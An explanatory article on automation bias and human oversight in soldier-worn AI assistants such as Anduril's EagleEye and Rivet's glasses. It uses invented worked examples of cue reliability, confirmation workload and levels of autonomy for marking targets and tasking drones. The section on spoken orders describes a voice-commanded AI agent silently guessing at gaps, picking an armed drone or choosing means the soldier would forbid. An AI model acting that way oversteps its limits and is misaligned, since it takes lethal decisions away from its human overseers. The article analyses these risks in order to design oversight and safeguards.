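# Human oversight and automation bias in soldier-worn AI assistants

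## What soldier-worn AI assistants do and how people over-rely on them

A soldier-worn AI assistant is software in a helmet, glasses or a forearm display that interprets sensor data, advises the wearer, or acts for the wearer, for instance by passing an order to a drone. Much of its advice comes as cues, which are marks, arrows, pictures or sounds that point to something, such as a person who may be a target. The United States Army is paying several companies to develop these devices for infantry on foot, and one of those companies is promoting its version in Australia.

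Human oversight here means that a person who is able to disagree with the assistant's output reviews it before anything follows from it. This works only as well as the person checks. People who work with automation that is usually right tend to stop checking it. Researchers first studied this tendency in cockpits and control rooms and named it automation bias. The same problem arises with a worn device, which displays its advice directly over the scene it describes and may leave the wearer only a second or two to respond.

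### The devices as of late 2026

The Army's current effort grew out of a failed one, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), an augmented-reality headset that laid computer graphics over the wearer's view. Microsoft was its first prime contractor. The Army expected to spend up to $22 billion on it, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Soldiers who tested the headset complained about its weight and shape and said it made them nauseous. The Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* also reports poor performance in low light, and cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that version 1.2 did not adequately fix the faults of versions 1.0 and 1.1.

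In April 2025 the Army let Anduril, a defence technology company, take over the IVAS headset contract from Microsoft. The Army also cancelled the operational assessment of version 1.2 and, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, does not intend to test, produce or field any version of IVAS. After nearly $2 billion of spending, almost 10,000 headsets are in storage, according to Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) cites the programme as an example of waste.

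The complaints about IVAS are credible because they came from soldiers who wore the device, but they concern comfort and eyesight, not whether wearers believed marks that were wrong. Making the headset lighter would not answer that question and may make it more pressing, since soldiers will keep a comfortable display on for longer.

The successor programme is Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), which the Army intends to be the main information and command display for companies and smaller units on foot, by day and night. DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025) reported the first two prototype contracts, $159 million for Anduril and $195 million for Rivet, a startup in Washington. In March 2026, Elbit America announced that it had won a third, worth $120.5 million (Hartley, 2026, *Elbit America Awarded U.S. Army Contract to Establish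 a New Class*).

Anduril's entry is part of its EagleEye product family. *Anduril unveils EagleEye super soldier helmets for Army SBMC program* (Maher, 2025) lists four variants, one of them built for the Army, and names Meta, Oakley and Qualcomm among the partners. The set that soldiers tried in 2026 consists of display glasses, a bar of night and thermal sensors that folds down over them after dark, a body-worn computer, a battery and a controller. Quay Barnett, who manages the company's warfighter systems, told reporters in August 2026 that the 75th Ranger Regiment had tested these phase-one systems two weeks earlier at the company's Seattle site. He also said Anduril had already delivered them, which the company then corrected. DefenseScoop reported that Anduril still owns the sets and that they do not count as deliveries under the contract. The formal deliverable will be 170 prototypes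 of a redesigned phase-two set, with testing to start in late January or early February 2027. The Army could choose a winner in fiscal 2028. In August, Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote the Rangers' opinions of the system.

The redesign affects oversight as well as fit. Barnett does not think the fold-down bar is the right solution for night use, and phase two moves to digital night vision, which shows the camera picture and the assistant's overlays together on high-resolution displays close to the eye. A wearer of clear glasses can look past an overlay and see the world directly, whereas a wearer of digital night vision sees another picture from the same device behind it. The controller's quick release partly remedies this by clearing the graphics and returning the wearer to a plain view.

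Rivet's Hard Spec looks more like ordinary eyewear and is linked to a small computer that the soldier carries. Rivet's founder, Dave Marra, told Defense One that he wanted soldiers to control robots by speaking and the system to recognise things on the battlefield that "could be a target" (*Army picks startup Rivet to build AI-enabled soldier glasses*, 2025). He planned trials every 45 or 90 days, each with at least a dozen sets, in which company staff would stay with the soldiers for a whole mission or exercise. According to Marra, Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes to the Army by October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). Terrill also reports Marra's longer-term idea of a soldier commanding an AI agent that commands the drones. Terrill contrasts the Hard Spec with an Anduril headset resembling IVAS, a description that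 fits EagleEye's helmet version better than the glasses Barnett showed.

In its announcement, Elbit reports a contract but no delivered prototype, and says that future soldiers will "decide in milliseconds". That slogan should worry anyone responsible for oversight. A person needs around a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, so a decision made in milliseconds would leave no time for a human check.

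Wrist displays are at an earlier stage of development. Military Times' *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display* (2026) describes Alpha, a flexible forearm screen from Smack Technologies. Alpha had been in development for about four months and had no working prototype. The company's chief executive, Andy Markoff, a former Marine Raider, expects a prototype within a year and perhaps contracts within two. He prefers a wrist display partly because eyewear fogs up in the jungle.

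In August 2025, a company of the 10th Mountain Division took a surrogate SBMC set, a stand-in for the future system, on two reconnaissance missions in Louisiana. The company used it to identify targets and successfully task drones, according to an Army public-affairs photo caption (Montanaro, 2025, *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025*). The caption is good evidence that the exercise took place, but it doesn't include the number of wrong identifications or explain how the soldiers would have caught one.

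Simpler networked displays are in regular production. Elbit America won a $212 million order in May 2026 for the Army's binocular night-vision goggle, the ENVG-B (Soldier Systems, *Elbit America Secures $212 Million Delivery Order Under Multi-Year Contract*, 2026). L3Harris (2025) describes two-way links between its own ENVG-B goggles and drones or command systems. SBMC adds software that interprets the scene for the wearer, but this software is still at the prototype stage.

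Anduril's Australian subsidiary showed EagleEye in Canberra in November 2025. In *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*, Majumdar reports no order but says the company considers EagleEye suitable for two Australian programmes: Land 300, for close combat, and Land 4140, for communications and decision-making.

### From sensor to action

In an invented example, a squad leader is taking eight soldiers along a street at dusk, in a town where most of the residents have stayed. Her glasses draw a red outline round a figure on a flat roof 150 metres ahead and add the label "armed". The man is a resident mending a water tank with a pipe in his hands, but she has no way of knowing yet that the label is wrong. The assistant has marked six other people since the morning, all correctly, and she has been awake for nineteen hours. A small drone is overhead, and she can send it to the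 roof with a few words. Her platoon leader, two streets away, sees the same mark on a map. A man with a rifle is standing in a doorway across the road from her, and the assistant has not marked him.

The surrogate system in Louisiana combined low-light and thermal sensors, according to another of Montanaro's captions, and both kinds have limits that the wearer cannot see. A typical thermal camera has 640 pixels across a 40-degree field of view, so at 150 metres each pixel covers about 16 centimetres. At that distance, a metre-long pipe and a rifle would both appear about six pixels long and less than one pixel thick.

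Recognition software has to interpret those six pixels. According to Anduril, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, its software platform Lattice uses machine learning to "detect, track, and classify every object of interest in an operator's vicinity". Detecting means finding a region of the picture that resembles a person. Tracking means following that region from frame to frame. To classify it, a typical program scores each label on a list and marks the display when a label's score reaches a threshold chosen by a designer. If the threshold is 0.70 and the man with the pipe scores 0.71 for "armed", he gets the same red outline as a man who scores 0.99, unless the designers chose to show the difference. A lower threshold would find more armed people but would also mark more people carrying pipes as armed.

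The mark is then shared with other soldiers over the network. Frag Out Magazine's *Kägwerks & Anduril Deliver Next-Generation Soldier Borne Mission Command* describes the hardware that supports Anduril's software: a body-worn computer and radios that connect to each other without fixed towers. Sharing is a large part of what the makers are selling. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told DefenseScoop that troops want to see every enemy "that somebody has located", and Hartley promises threat data across the whole unit in real time. This complicates oversight because a shared mark can look like independent confirmation. When the platoon leader radios that he too has an armed man on that roof, he seems to confirm what the squad leader sees, but he is looking at a copy of her mark, so both are confident because of a single observation. If the radio link drops, a mark may also stay on a map after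 the person has climbed down.

How the display presents information affects how easily the wearer can check it. When the glasses outline a man as armed, the squad leader sees an armed man where she would otherwise have seen a man holding something. A forearm screen keeps the claim separate from the scene, and she has to look down to read it. Smack's Alpha would go beyond locations and show "actionable decision options" that take account of neighbouring units and the wider campaign. Markoff told Military Times that the goal is to inform the operator's decision, not to have AI make it. But a recommended course of action is harder to verify than a mark, because the squad leader can look again at a marked roof but cannot see the campaign considerations behind a recommendation. Checking those is especially hard when she has no contact with her commander, which is the situation Smack designed the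 device for.

The soldier might then study the figure through her rifle's optic, ask another soldier with a better angle, or do nothing and accept the mark. In the prototypes, she would operate the assistant by hand or voice. Anduril has reworked its controller into a dial that she turns and presses, and has cut some functions from 21 clicks to two. Fewer clicks help a soldier under fire, but they also remove pauses in which she might have changed her mind.

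EagleEye's announced functions include tasking drones, controlling ground robots and calling for fires (requesting artillery or air strikes), according to Defense Advancement's *AI-Powered Helmet System Unveiled for Warfighter Command & Control*. In the Louisiana exercise Montanaro describes, soldiers could task a drone, hand it to someone else and watch its live video. On the street, the squad leader could move her soldiers behind a wall, send the drone for a closer look, report the man, or open fire. If the mark is wrong, she loses a minute by moving behind the wall or uses some battery by sending the drone. A false report is harder to retract once others have acted on it, and a shot cannot be undone.

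### Signals from the wearer's body

Some developers want to use measurements of the body, called bio-signals, to read the wearer's response directly or to estimate how tired or overloaded the wearer is. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp or in the ear to record the faint voltages that large groups of brain cells produce when active together. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles; at the wrist, it picks up the signals that move the fingers, even when the movement is slight. Eye trackers use small cameras, usually with infrared light, to measure where a person is looking and how wide the pupils are. Heart-rate sensors count beats using electrodes on the chest or light shone through the skin, and variation in the time between beats is a rough sign of strain.

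Most of these sensors are already sold to civilians. Smartwatches measure heart rate, Apple's Vision Pro headset lets users select things by looking at them, and in 2025 Meta began selling display glasses controlled by an EMG wristband. Consumers can buy EEG headbands for meditation or sleep, but using EEG to command military equipment or flag targets is still at the research stage. Meta's partnership with Anduril is an obvious way for the wristband to reach soldiers. However, the phase-one parts that DefenseScoop lists include a hand controller but no muscle or brain sensor, and Anduril is developing voice control with its own money.

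### Over-reliance and its opposite

Five terms describe what can go wrong between a wearer and an assistant.

| Term | Meaning | Infantry example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, in place of one's own checking | After a week of correct marks, a squad leader stops using her optic to examine the people her glasses outline. |
| Commission error | Acting on wrong automated advice | She fires at the man with the pipe because the glasses label him "armed". |
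| Omission error | Missing something because the automation did not flag it | She leads her squad past the rifleman in the doorway because he carries no mark. |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting automated advice that is correct | After two false marks in the morning, a machine gunner ignores a true one in the afternoon. |
| Dependence | Losing the ability or readiness to do a task without the assistant | When the battery dies, a patrol that has always followed arrows on a display cannot find its way back by map and compass. |

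An investigator can count commission and omission errors, but a single bad shot does not prove automation bias, because the bias is a disposition. A soldier may check as carefully as time allows, act on a cue they had good reason to believe, and still be wrong. To establish bias, an investigator has to compare how much a person relies on the cues with how accurate the cues are.

The usual measure of that accuracy is cue reliability, the share of cues that are correct. It is easy to mistake for a fixed property of the software. Let *a* be the share of people in view who are armed, *h* the share of armed people whom the software marks, and *f* the share of unarmed people whom it marks by mistake. Then

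$$\text{cue reliability} = \frac{h\,a}{h\,a + f\,(1-a)}$$

Suppose the software marks 90 per cent of armed people as armed and wrongly marks 2 per cent of unarmed people. On a training range where half of 1,000 figures carry weapons, it produces 450 correct marks and 10 wrong ones, so about 98 per cent of its marks are correct. In a town where 10 people in 1,000 are armed, the same software produces 9 correct marks and about 20 wrong ones, so only about 31 per cent are correct. These numbers are invented, but the marks of any detector that sometimes mistakes unarmed people for armed ones become less reliable as armed people become rarer. A soldier who rightly learned to trust the marks on the range would show automation bias if she trusted them as much in the town.

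Cue reliability also does not account for people the software failed to mark. An assistant could be right in 98 per cent of its cues and still miss half the armed people in a town, and a soldier who knew only the first figure would be badly prepared to meet someone it had missed. The rate of commission errors depends on how often the software marks people wrongly, while the rate of omission errors depends on how often it fails to mark people it should.

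How much a wearer should rely on a cue depends on the action as well as the cue's accuracy. A cue that is right one time in three is ample reason to step behind a wall, but it is far too unreliable to justify firing, for which the law of war and the rules of engagement set the standard.

The same person can trust an assistant too much on some cues and too little on others, so a single scale from too little trust to too much is misleading. Imagine that two sergeants, Ruiz and Cole, each receive 100 cues, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Ruiz accepts 60 of the right cues and 15 of the wrong ones, while Cole accepts 72 of the right cues and 3 of the wrong ones. Both accept 75 cues, so they would look the same in a log of how often each follows the assistant. But Ruiz makes 35 mistakes, rejecting 20 right cues and accepting 15 wrong ones, while Cole makes 11.

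A general warning to be more sceptical would not help Ruiz much. If she responded by accepting 40 of the right cues and 10 of the wrong ones, she would make five fewer commission errors, but her rejections of good advice would double to 40. She accepts right and wrong cues at the same rate, so her choices do not distinguish between them. Cole has some way of telling good cues from bad ones. Perhaps he looks at what the figure is holding, or knows that the thermal camera is poor at that range. Ruiz needs that ability, and trusting the assistant more or less overall will not give it to her.

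Dependence is another separate matter. Cole might judge every cue well and still become slow at searching rooflines himself after a year of letting the glasses search them first. The record of his 100 cues would not show this, because he had the assistant on for all of them.

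## Deciding what the assistant may do without asking

How much a wearer has to check depends on what the assistant may do by itself. If it can only draw a mark, a wrong one does no harm until somebody acts on it, but if it can also share the mark or send a drone, the mistake can have consequences before anyone has checked it. Before a unit takes the device out, someone has to decide which actions need the wearer's agreement and what counts as agreeing.

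The assistant needs more than one setting for what it may do without asking, because it both draws maps and helps to direct weapons. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automated work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each of these to a different degree. A thermal camera and recognition software do most of the squad leader's gathering and analysis even if she makes every choice herself.

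The paper describes degrees of automation using a ten-step scale that Sheridan had developed earlier with William Verplank. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts without regard to the human. Four settings adapted from it cover most of what a soldier-worn assistant might do. An assistant that *informs* displays what it has found and leaves the wearer to think of a response. One that *recommends* proposes a response, which the wearer then carries out. One that *acts after confirmation* carries out its own proposal once the wearer approves it. One that *acts unless stopped* carries out its proposal unless the wearer objects within a limited time.

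Moving from requiring confirmation to acting unless stopped is the largest step, because the assistant then treats a soldier's silence as consent. She may be silent because she is busy, wounded or looking the other way. If confirmation were required, the assistant would do nothing in those cases.

Parasuraman and colleagues developed the scheme for systems such as cockpits and air traffic control. It helps organise the choice but isn't based on trials with infantry. They judge a level of automation first by its effect on the operator's performance, then by the automation's reliability and how much harm a wrong outcome would do. They would accept a high level of automation for a dangerous decision if a person has no time to respond, as when a nuclear reactor shuts itself down.

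### Five functions, four settings

The entries below are illustrations and do not describe any company's announced product.

| Function | Informs | Recommends | Acts after confirmation | Acts unless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Shows the squad's position | Proposes a route | Sends the new route to every soldier once the leader accepts it | Reroutes the squad after five seconds |
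| Casualty evacuation | Shows a casualty's location and heart rate | Proposes a pickup point and who should go first | Transmits the request once the medic approves it | Transmits the request after thirty seconds |
| Drone tasking | Shows which drones are free | Proposes sending one to a roof | Sends it once the wearer agrees | Sends a drone to look at every new mark |
| Target marking | Outlines a person | Adds the label "armed" on the wearer's own display | Shares the label with the platoon once the wearer confirms it | Shares every label after a few seconds |
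| Engagement | Shows the range and the positions of friendly soldiers | Proposes a target and a weapon | Strikes with an armed drone once the wearer approves | Strikes unless the wearer cancels |

The right column for each function depends mostly on how hard the action is to undo and what it costs to wait.

The assistant can reasonably change one soldier's route without asking, since the risk is mostly small and a wearer who notices a bad route can turn round. A new route for the whole squad should wait for the leader. Neighbouring units plan their fire around where they expect the squad to be, and an unannounced change could put eight soldiers in front of friendly machine guns.

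Waiting can kill a casualty, and a medic with both hands on a wound may be unable to press a button. There is therefore a good argument for letting the assistant transmit the location and the alert unless the medic stops it. A false request may send a helicopter crew into danger for nothing, but the medic can usually cancel it before the aircraft leaves. However, the assistant should only recommend which of two wounded soldiers goes first, because it has little information about them beyond their heart rates.

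The setting for drone tasking has to depend on what the drone carries. One word of confirmation is enough for sending an unarmed drone to look at a roof, which uses some battery and may give away the squad's position. But if the nearest free drone carries a warhead, the same word may begin an attack. Any order that could end in a strike should fall under the stricter setting for engagement, whichever menu the wearer uses to give it.

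The assistant has to mark some things automatically, because an outline is useless to the wearer if she must approve it before seeing it. The important distinction is between showing a label on her own display and sharing it with others, who can mistake it for a second observation. The assistant should either wait for a person to confirm the label "armed" before sending it over the network or clearly mark it as unconfirmed.

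For engagements against people, the most autonomous setting that can be defended is one that requires a soldier's confirmation, and only if the soldier really makes the decision. Incoming weapons can be an exception. Some armoured vehicles already carry systems that fire automatically at an approaching rocket because no crew could react in time, and an assistant that directed a gun against attacking drones might qualify for the same reason.

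Letting the assistant act unless stopped also works only if the wearer knows it is about to act. Lieutenant Colonel Shannon Beers's study of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises, describes pilots who lacked that knowledge. Boeing's flight-control software pushed the nose down based on a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the flight manuals. When the sensor failed, pilots faced repeated nose-down commands from a system they had never heard of, and 346 people died. A soldier on foot has less attention to spare than an airline pilot for working out what her equipment is doing.

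### When confirmation is a real decision

A wearer's approval is a decision if she could have discovered that the assistant was wrong, had time to do so, and could have refused without undue trouble. A log of the button press does not show whether these conditions were met.

To discover that the assistant has marked something wrongly, a soldier needs evidence that doesn't come from the mark, such as a look through a rifle optic or a report from a soldier with a better angle. Looking at the red outline again doesn't provide that evidence, and neither does hearing from the platoon leader that he sees it too. Refusing also has to be as easy as agreeing, because a design in which "yes" takes one press and "no" opens a menu biases soldiers toward "yes".

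The wearer also needs to know what she is approving. A prompt that reads "Engage?" combines at least three claims: that the object is a weapon, that the man holding it is a lawful target, and that nobody behind him will be hit. She might have checked only one of these and think that is all she is confirming.

Then there is time, which designers can calculate before anyone puts the device on. Suppose that the street fills up and the assistant, which had marked six people since the morning, begins to produce eight cues a minute. Suppose also that a proper check takes ten seconds: finding the figure in the optic, looking at the hands, and looking round for anything that explains them. With *λ* cues a minute and *t* seconds for each check, the attention required is

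$$\lambda t = 8 \times 10 = 80 \text{ seconds in every minute}$$

If a leader receives eight cues a minute and each takes 10 seconds to check, she could check only six even if she did nothing else. She is also leading eight soldiers, listening to the radio and watching her footing. If that leaves a third of her attention for the cues, she has 20 seconds a minute, enough for two checks. She can leave the other six cues unchecked or give all eight two and a half seconds each, which is hardly long enough to raise the optic.

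In the town described earlier, where only about 31 per cent of the marks were correct, roughly four of the six unchecked cues would be wrong. Requiring her to confirm each cue before the assistant acts would not help. She would confirm eight cues a minute, at least six of them without checking, and the record would show that a human had approved them all.

Bringing the total below 60 seconds is not enough either, because cues arrive in clusters. Let *ρ* be the share of the available time that checking takes up. If cues arrive at random and every check takes exactly *t* seconds, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

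$$\text{average wait} = \frac{\rho\, t}{2(1-\rho)}$$

At 4.8 cues a minute and 10 seconds per check, a wearer who did nothing but check cues would be busy for 48 seconds of each minute, so *ρ* is 0.8. The average cue would wait 20 seconds before she started checking it. An assistant that acts unless stopped within five seconds would have acted long before she reached most of its proposals. To give her a meaningful chance to object, the time allowed has to cover both the wait and the check.

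Designers can reduce the load in several ways, but each has drawbacks. Raising the threshold for a mark produces fewer cues, but the assistant misses more armed people. Spreading the checks over the squad works only if the other soldiers are not busy with their own cues. Better cue design can shorten a check. The option with the fewest drawbacks is usually to stop asking for confirmation where a mistake would do little harm, so the wearer can use their few free seconds on more consequential actions.

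For the figure on the roof, the worst arrangement would offer the squad leader a strike and a "yes" button. A better one would let her send the unarmed drone to look by saying a few words. At 20 metres, each pixel of the typical thermal camera described earlier covers about 2 centimetres, so the metre-long pipe that spanned six pixels from the street now spans about 46. A person watching the video has a fair chance of seeing that the pipe has no stock or magazine and is next to a water tank. Meanwhile, she moves her soldiers behind a wall, which is sensible whether or not the label is right, and the assistant keeps the label off the platoon leader's map.

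While a soldier checks something the assistant has marked on a roof, she is not watching the rifleman in the doorway, whom it never marked. Compulsory checks reduce commission errors, but they also take attention from the unmarked parts of the scene and can therefore increase omission errors, which is another reason to limit them.

### Spoken orders and AI agents

The squad leader in that example would probably give her order by voice, perhaps to an AI agent like the one Rivet's founder described to Terrill. An agent here is software that receives a goal and works out the steps itself.

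Suppose a soldier says, "Get eyes on that roof." A speech recogniser converts the speech to text. A language model turns the text into a structured command with separate entries for the action, the place, the drone and the time allowed. The agent turns the command into a plan by choosing a drone, a height and a route. The drone flies the plan and sends back video.

The speech recogniser has to work with gunfire, wind and whispering, and if it misses a "don't", it reverses the order. The language model has to work out what "that roof" means from where the soldier is facing or from the last mark on her display, and may pick the roof next door. Slang can also be ambiguous: "light up that doorway" can mean pointing an infrared lamp at it or shooting into it. When an order leaves something out, the model may fill the gap with a guess without telling her, such as choosing the nearest drone when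 that drone is armed. The agent can also interpret the goal correctly but choose a means she would have forbidden. For example, if she tells it to make sure that nobody leaves by the back door, it might fly a drone into the doorway.

Small error rates add up along such a chain. If the recogniser, language model, agent and drone each handle 98 per cent of orders correctly, and their errors are independent, about 92 per cent of orders will get through all four without error and roughly one in thirteen will go wrong somewhere. These figures are invented for illustration. No published trial appears to have measured the real error rates with soldiers under fire.

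Radio operators catch misheard orders with the read-back, in which the receiver repeats the order before carrying it out. This would work for a soldier-worn assistant if it read back its finished plan, since repeating the soldier's own words tests only the speech recogniser. The assistant might say, "Drone two, unarmed, north roof, look only, three minutes." That takes about four seconds and lets the soldier catch a wrong roof or an armed drone. The assistant should have to ask again before doing anything outside those terms.

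A read-back cannot expose a mistake that the wearer shares. If she orders a strike on the armed man and the assistant repeats "armed man, north roof", the read-back matches her order even if the man is only holding a pipe. She will also stop listening to read-backs if she hears fifty an hour.

So the chain needs limits that work even when no one is listening. An ordinary program between the agent and the drones can reject any command not on a short approved list. It can also block spoken commands to release weapons, confine a drone to a marked area and cancel an order after three minutes. The language model must not be able to alter this program. A stop command should bypass the model, and the drones need a safe default for when the radio link fails, since a stop command can't reach them then.

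### What current rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it sends most proposals for them to a demanding review by senior officials. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, although many people assume the directive requires one.

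Whether that review applies depends on who selects the target. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and cue potential targets. Interfaces must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, show the system's status, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

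In the engagement row of the table, a strike after confirmation would normally count as semi-autonomous, and a strike unless stopped would count as autonomous with a human supervisor. But the definition doesn't consider how carefully the operator selects targets. A wearer who approves eight proposals in a minute without looking at them still counts as having selected eight targets. A reviewer could object under the general requirement of appropriate judgement, but that requirement sets no minimum time for considering a proposal.

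Spoken orders blur the line further. If the squad leader tells an agent to strike the man by the water tank, she has selected the target, but if she tells it to deal with the roof and it picks the man, the software has selected him. A vague order could move the same equipment from one legal class to the other. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons could select targets and are semi-autonomous only because the rules for using them prevent it. An agent that directs armed drones would fit naturally in that group.

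Glasses that only mark people may fall outside the directive because they don't fire anything. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for a definition that covers any software able to select and engage targets, including software that commands the munitions of others. That definition would cover Rivet's imagined agent but probably not a system that only gives advice. House subcommittee language quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* goes further and includes AI used to develop targets or recommend engagements, which describes the squad leader's glasses quite well.

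The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but it also requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense that he was concerned a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He warned of friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has been working on its own provisions, though the Senate's bill did not specify what human judgement requires, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's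 AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the one to use, but anyone approving a device should check for a newer one. With yearly reviews, the wording could change more than once before the Army chooses a winner for Soldier Borne Mission Command in fiscal 2028. A developer who has recorded who makes each decision for each function, and in how many seconds, will find it easier to satisfy a new definition than one who has only written "semi-autonomous" on a form.

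Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the 2023 text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. In October 2026, Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that a congressional watchdog had found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects it surveyed included target-recognition weapons.

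The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the different terms other countries use. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO asks for appropriate judgement and care, and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia, where Anduril is promoting EagleEye, did not sign the statement. None of these terms specifies how much time a soldier should have to examine a location, such as a roof.

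Two international texts explicitly address automation bias. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding document that the United States launched in 2023, says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons also mentions the problem in its rolling text, a draft that the group revises as negotiations proceed. The Declaration's emphasis on training is reasonable, but even a well-trained squad leader cannot do 80 seconds of checking in a minute.

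The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to the report, experts have two years to draft a text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding. Until then, existing law determines who is responsible for a wrong strike, including through the criminal liability of commanders.

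### Faster decisions and nominal approval

People who want the assistant and the soldier more closely joined argue that the enemy determines how much time the soldier has to decide. Captain Hudson Pearce, in a paper on small-drone attacks that Air University summarises, points out that incoming drones can arrive faster than an operator can make sense of them. Pearce would have AI combine the sensor data and offer a few clear options, such as jamming the drone or shooting it down, and leave the choice to the operator. On this view, the drone would hit before a soldier without the assistant had made any decision, so withholding the assistant would not lead to a more careful one.

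Kahn adds that human control does not always improve safety. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the Navy tells the pilot to keep hands off the stick and watch, because the computer sets the right angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Bondar and Mande argue that one Ukrainian or Russian strike with a small piloted drone takes three to six people, and that armies cannot supply crews of that size for all the drones they expect to use. They also argue that waiting carries risks, since Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in combat.

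Unaided human judgement also fails. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls commanding a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks an AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

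The opposing argument is that the person who has to decide rarely gets the time an assistant saves. An army that can find targets faster will want to strike more of them, which again reduces the time for each one. The best-known example involves staff at screens, not soldiers wearing a device. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. It also quotes an argument from the Guardian about a school that Maven targeted using old information. The site had stopped being part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound by 2016 at the latest, but nobody had updated the database, and other people had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". If that account is right, a human could have approved every step without having to check whether the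 building was now a school.

A short list of options can also lead the user to overlook an important one that isn't on it. If the assistant offers the squad leader "strike", "jam" and "track", she may not think of shouting to the man on the roof. Any of the three to six people who now run a drone strike can say that something looks wrong. If an agent replaces most of them, one person has to notice problems while also supervising the work the others used to do.

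Ramos is interested in machines that flag contradictions, but he opposes letting them make the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open sky or on the ocean, where there is little to cause errors. In a street, a person at a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to fire, and he does not believe that more data will enable software to judge intent. His own account covers a single case in which no assistant was used, so it cannot show what an assistant would have done. It does show that several observers can agree and still be wrong, and an assistant that merely agreed with them would have made him more confident in a mistaken order.

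The argument for integration is strongest in cases like the catapult, where the threat is an object, the right responses are few and known in advance, and a mistake means losing a drone. It is much weaker for deciding whether a man on a roof is a fighter, because the slow part is finding out what he is doing, and a faster interface does not make him easier to see. Whether the soldier still makes the decision or only presses a button depends on how the designers use the time they save. They could limit engagement proposals to the number the wearer can check, which is two for a squad leader with 20 seconds to spare each minute, and show the remaining figures as plain outlines with no label or button. They could also have the assistant display evidence against its own label, such as a low score or a water tank on the roof.

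## Designing visual cues that the soldier still checks

Whether the wearer checks a visual cue, and how long the check takes, depends partly on what the cue looks like and where it appears. If the assistant draws a red outline over a man on a roof, the squad leader doesn't have to search the roofline for him. But the outline also puts the assistant's conclusion where she would look for evidence, and she can easily mistake reading the outline for looking at the man. In several experiments, the cues that saved people the most time when right were also the ones they questioned least when wrong.

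### How a cue shortens a search

Suppose someone is looking for one target among similar objects, inspects them one at a time and stops on finding it. On average the target turns up about halfway through, so

$$\text{unaided search time} = a + \frac{nT}{2}$$

Here *n* is the number of objects that are not the target, and *T* is the time needed to inspect one of them and rule it out. The constant *a* covers whatever does not depend on the number of objects, mainly confirming that the object found really is the target and then responding. A perfect cue sends the person straight to a single object:

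$$\text{search time with a perfect cue} = a + T$$

*Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) applies this model to an earlier experiment by the same team, in which people looked for one object among 32 placed around a room. A cue that was always right cut the average time from 10 seconds to 5. Solving *a* + 16*T* = 10 and *a* + *T* = 5 gives about a third of a second for *T* and 4.7 seconds for *a*.

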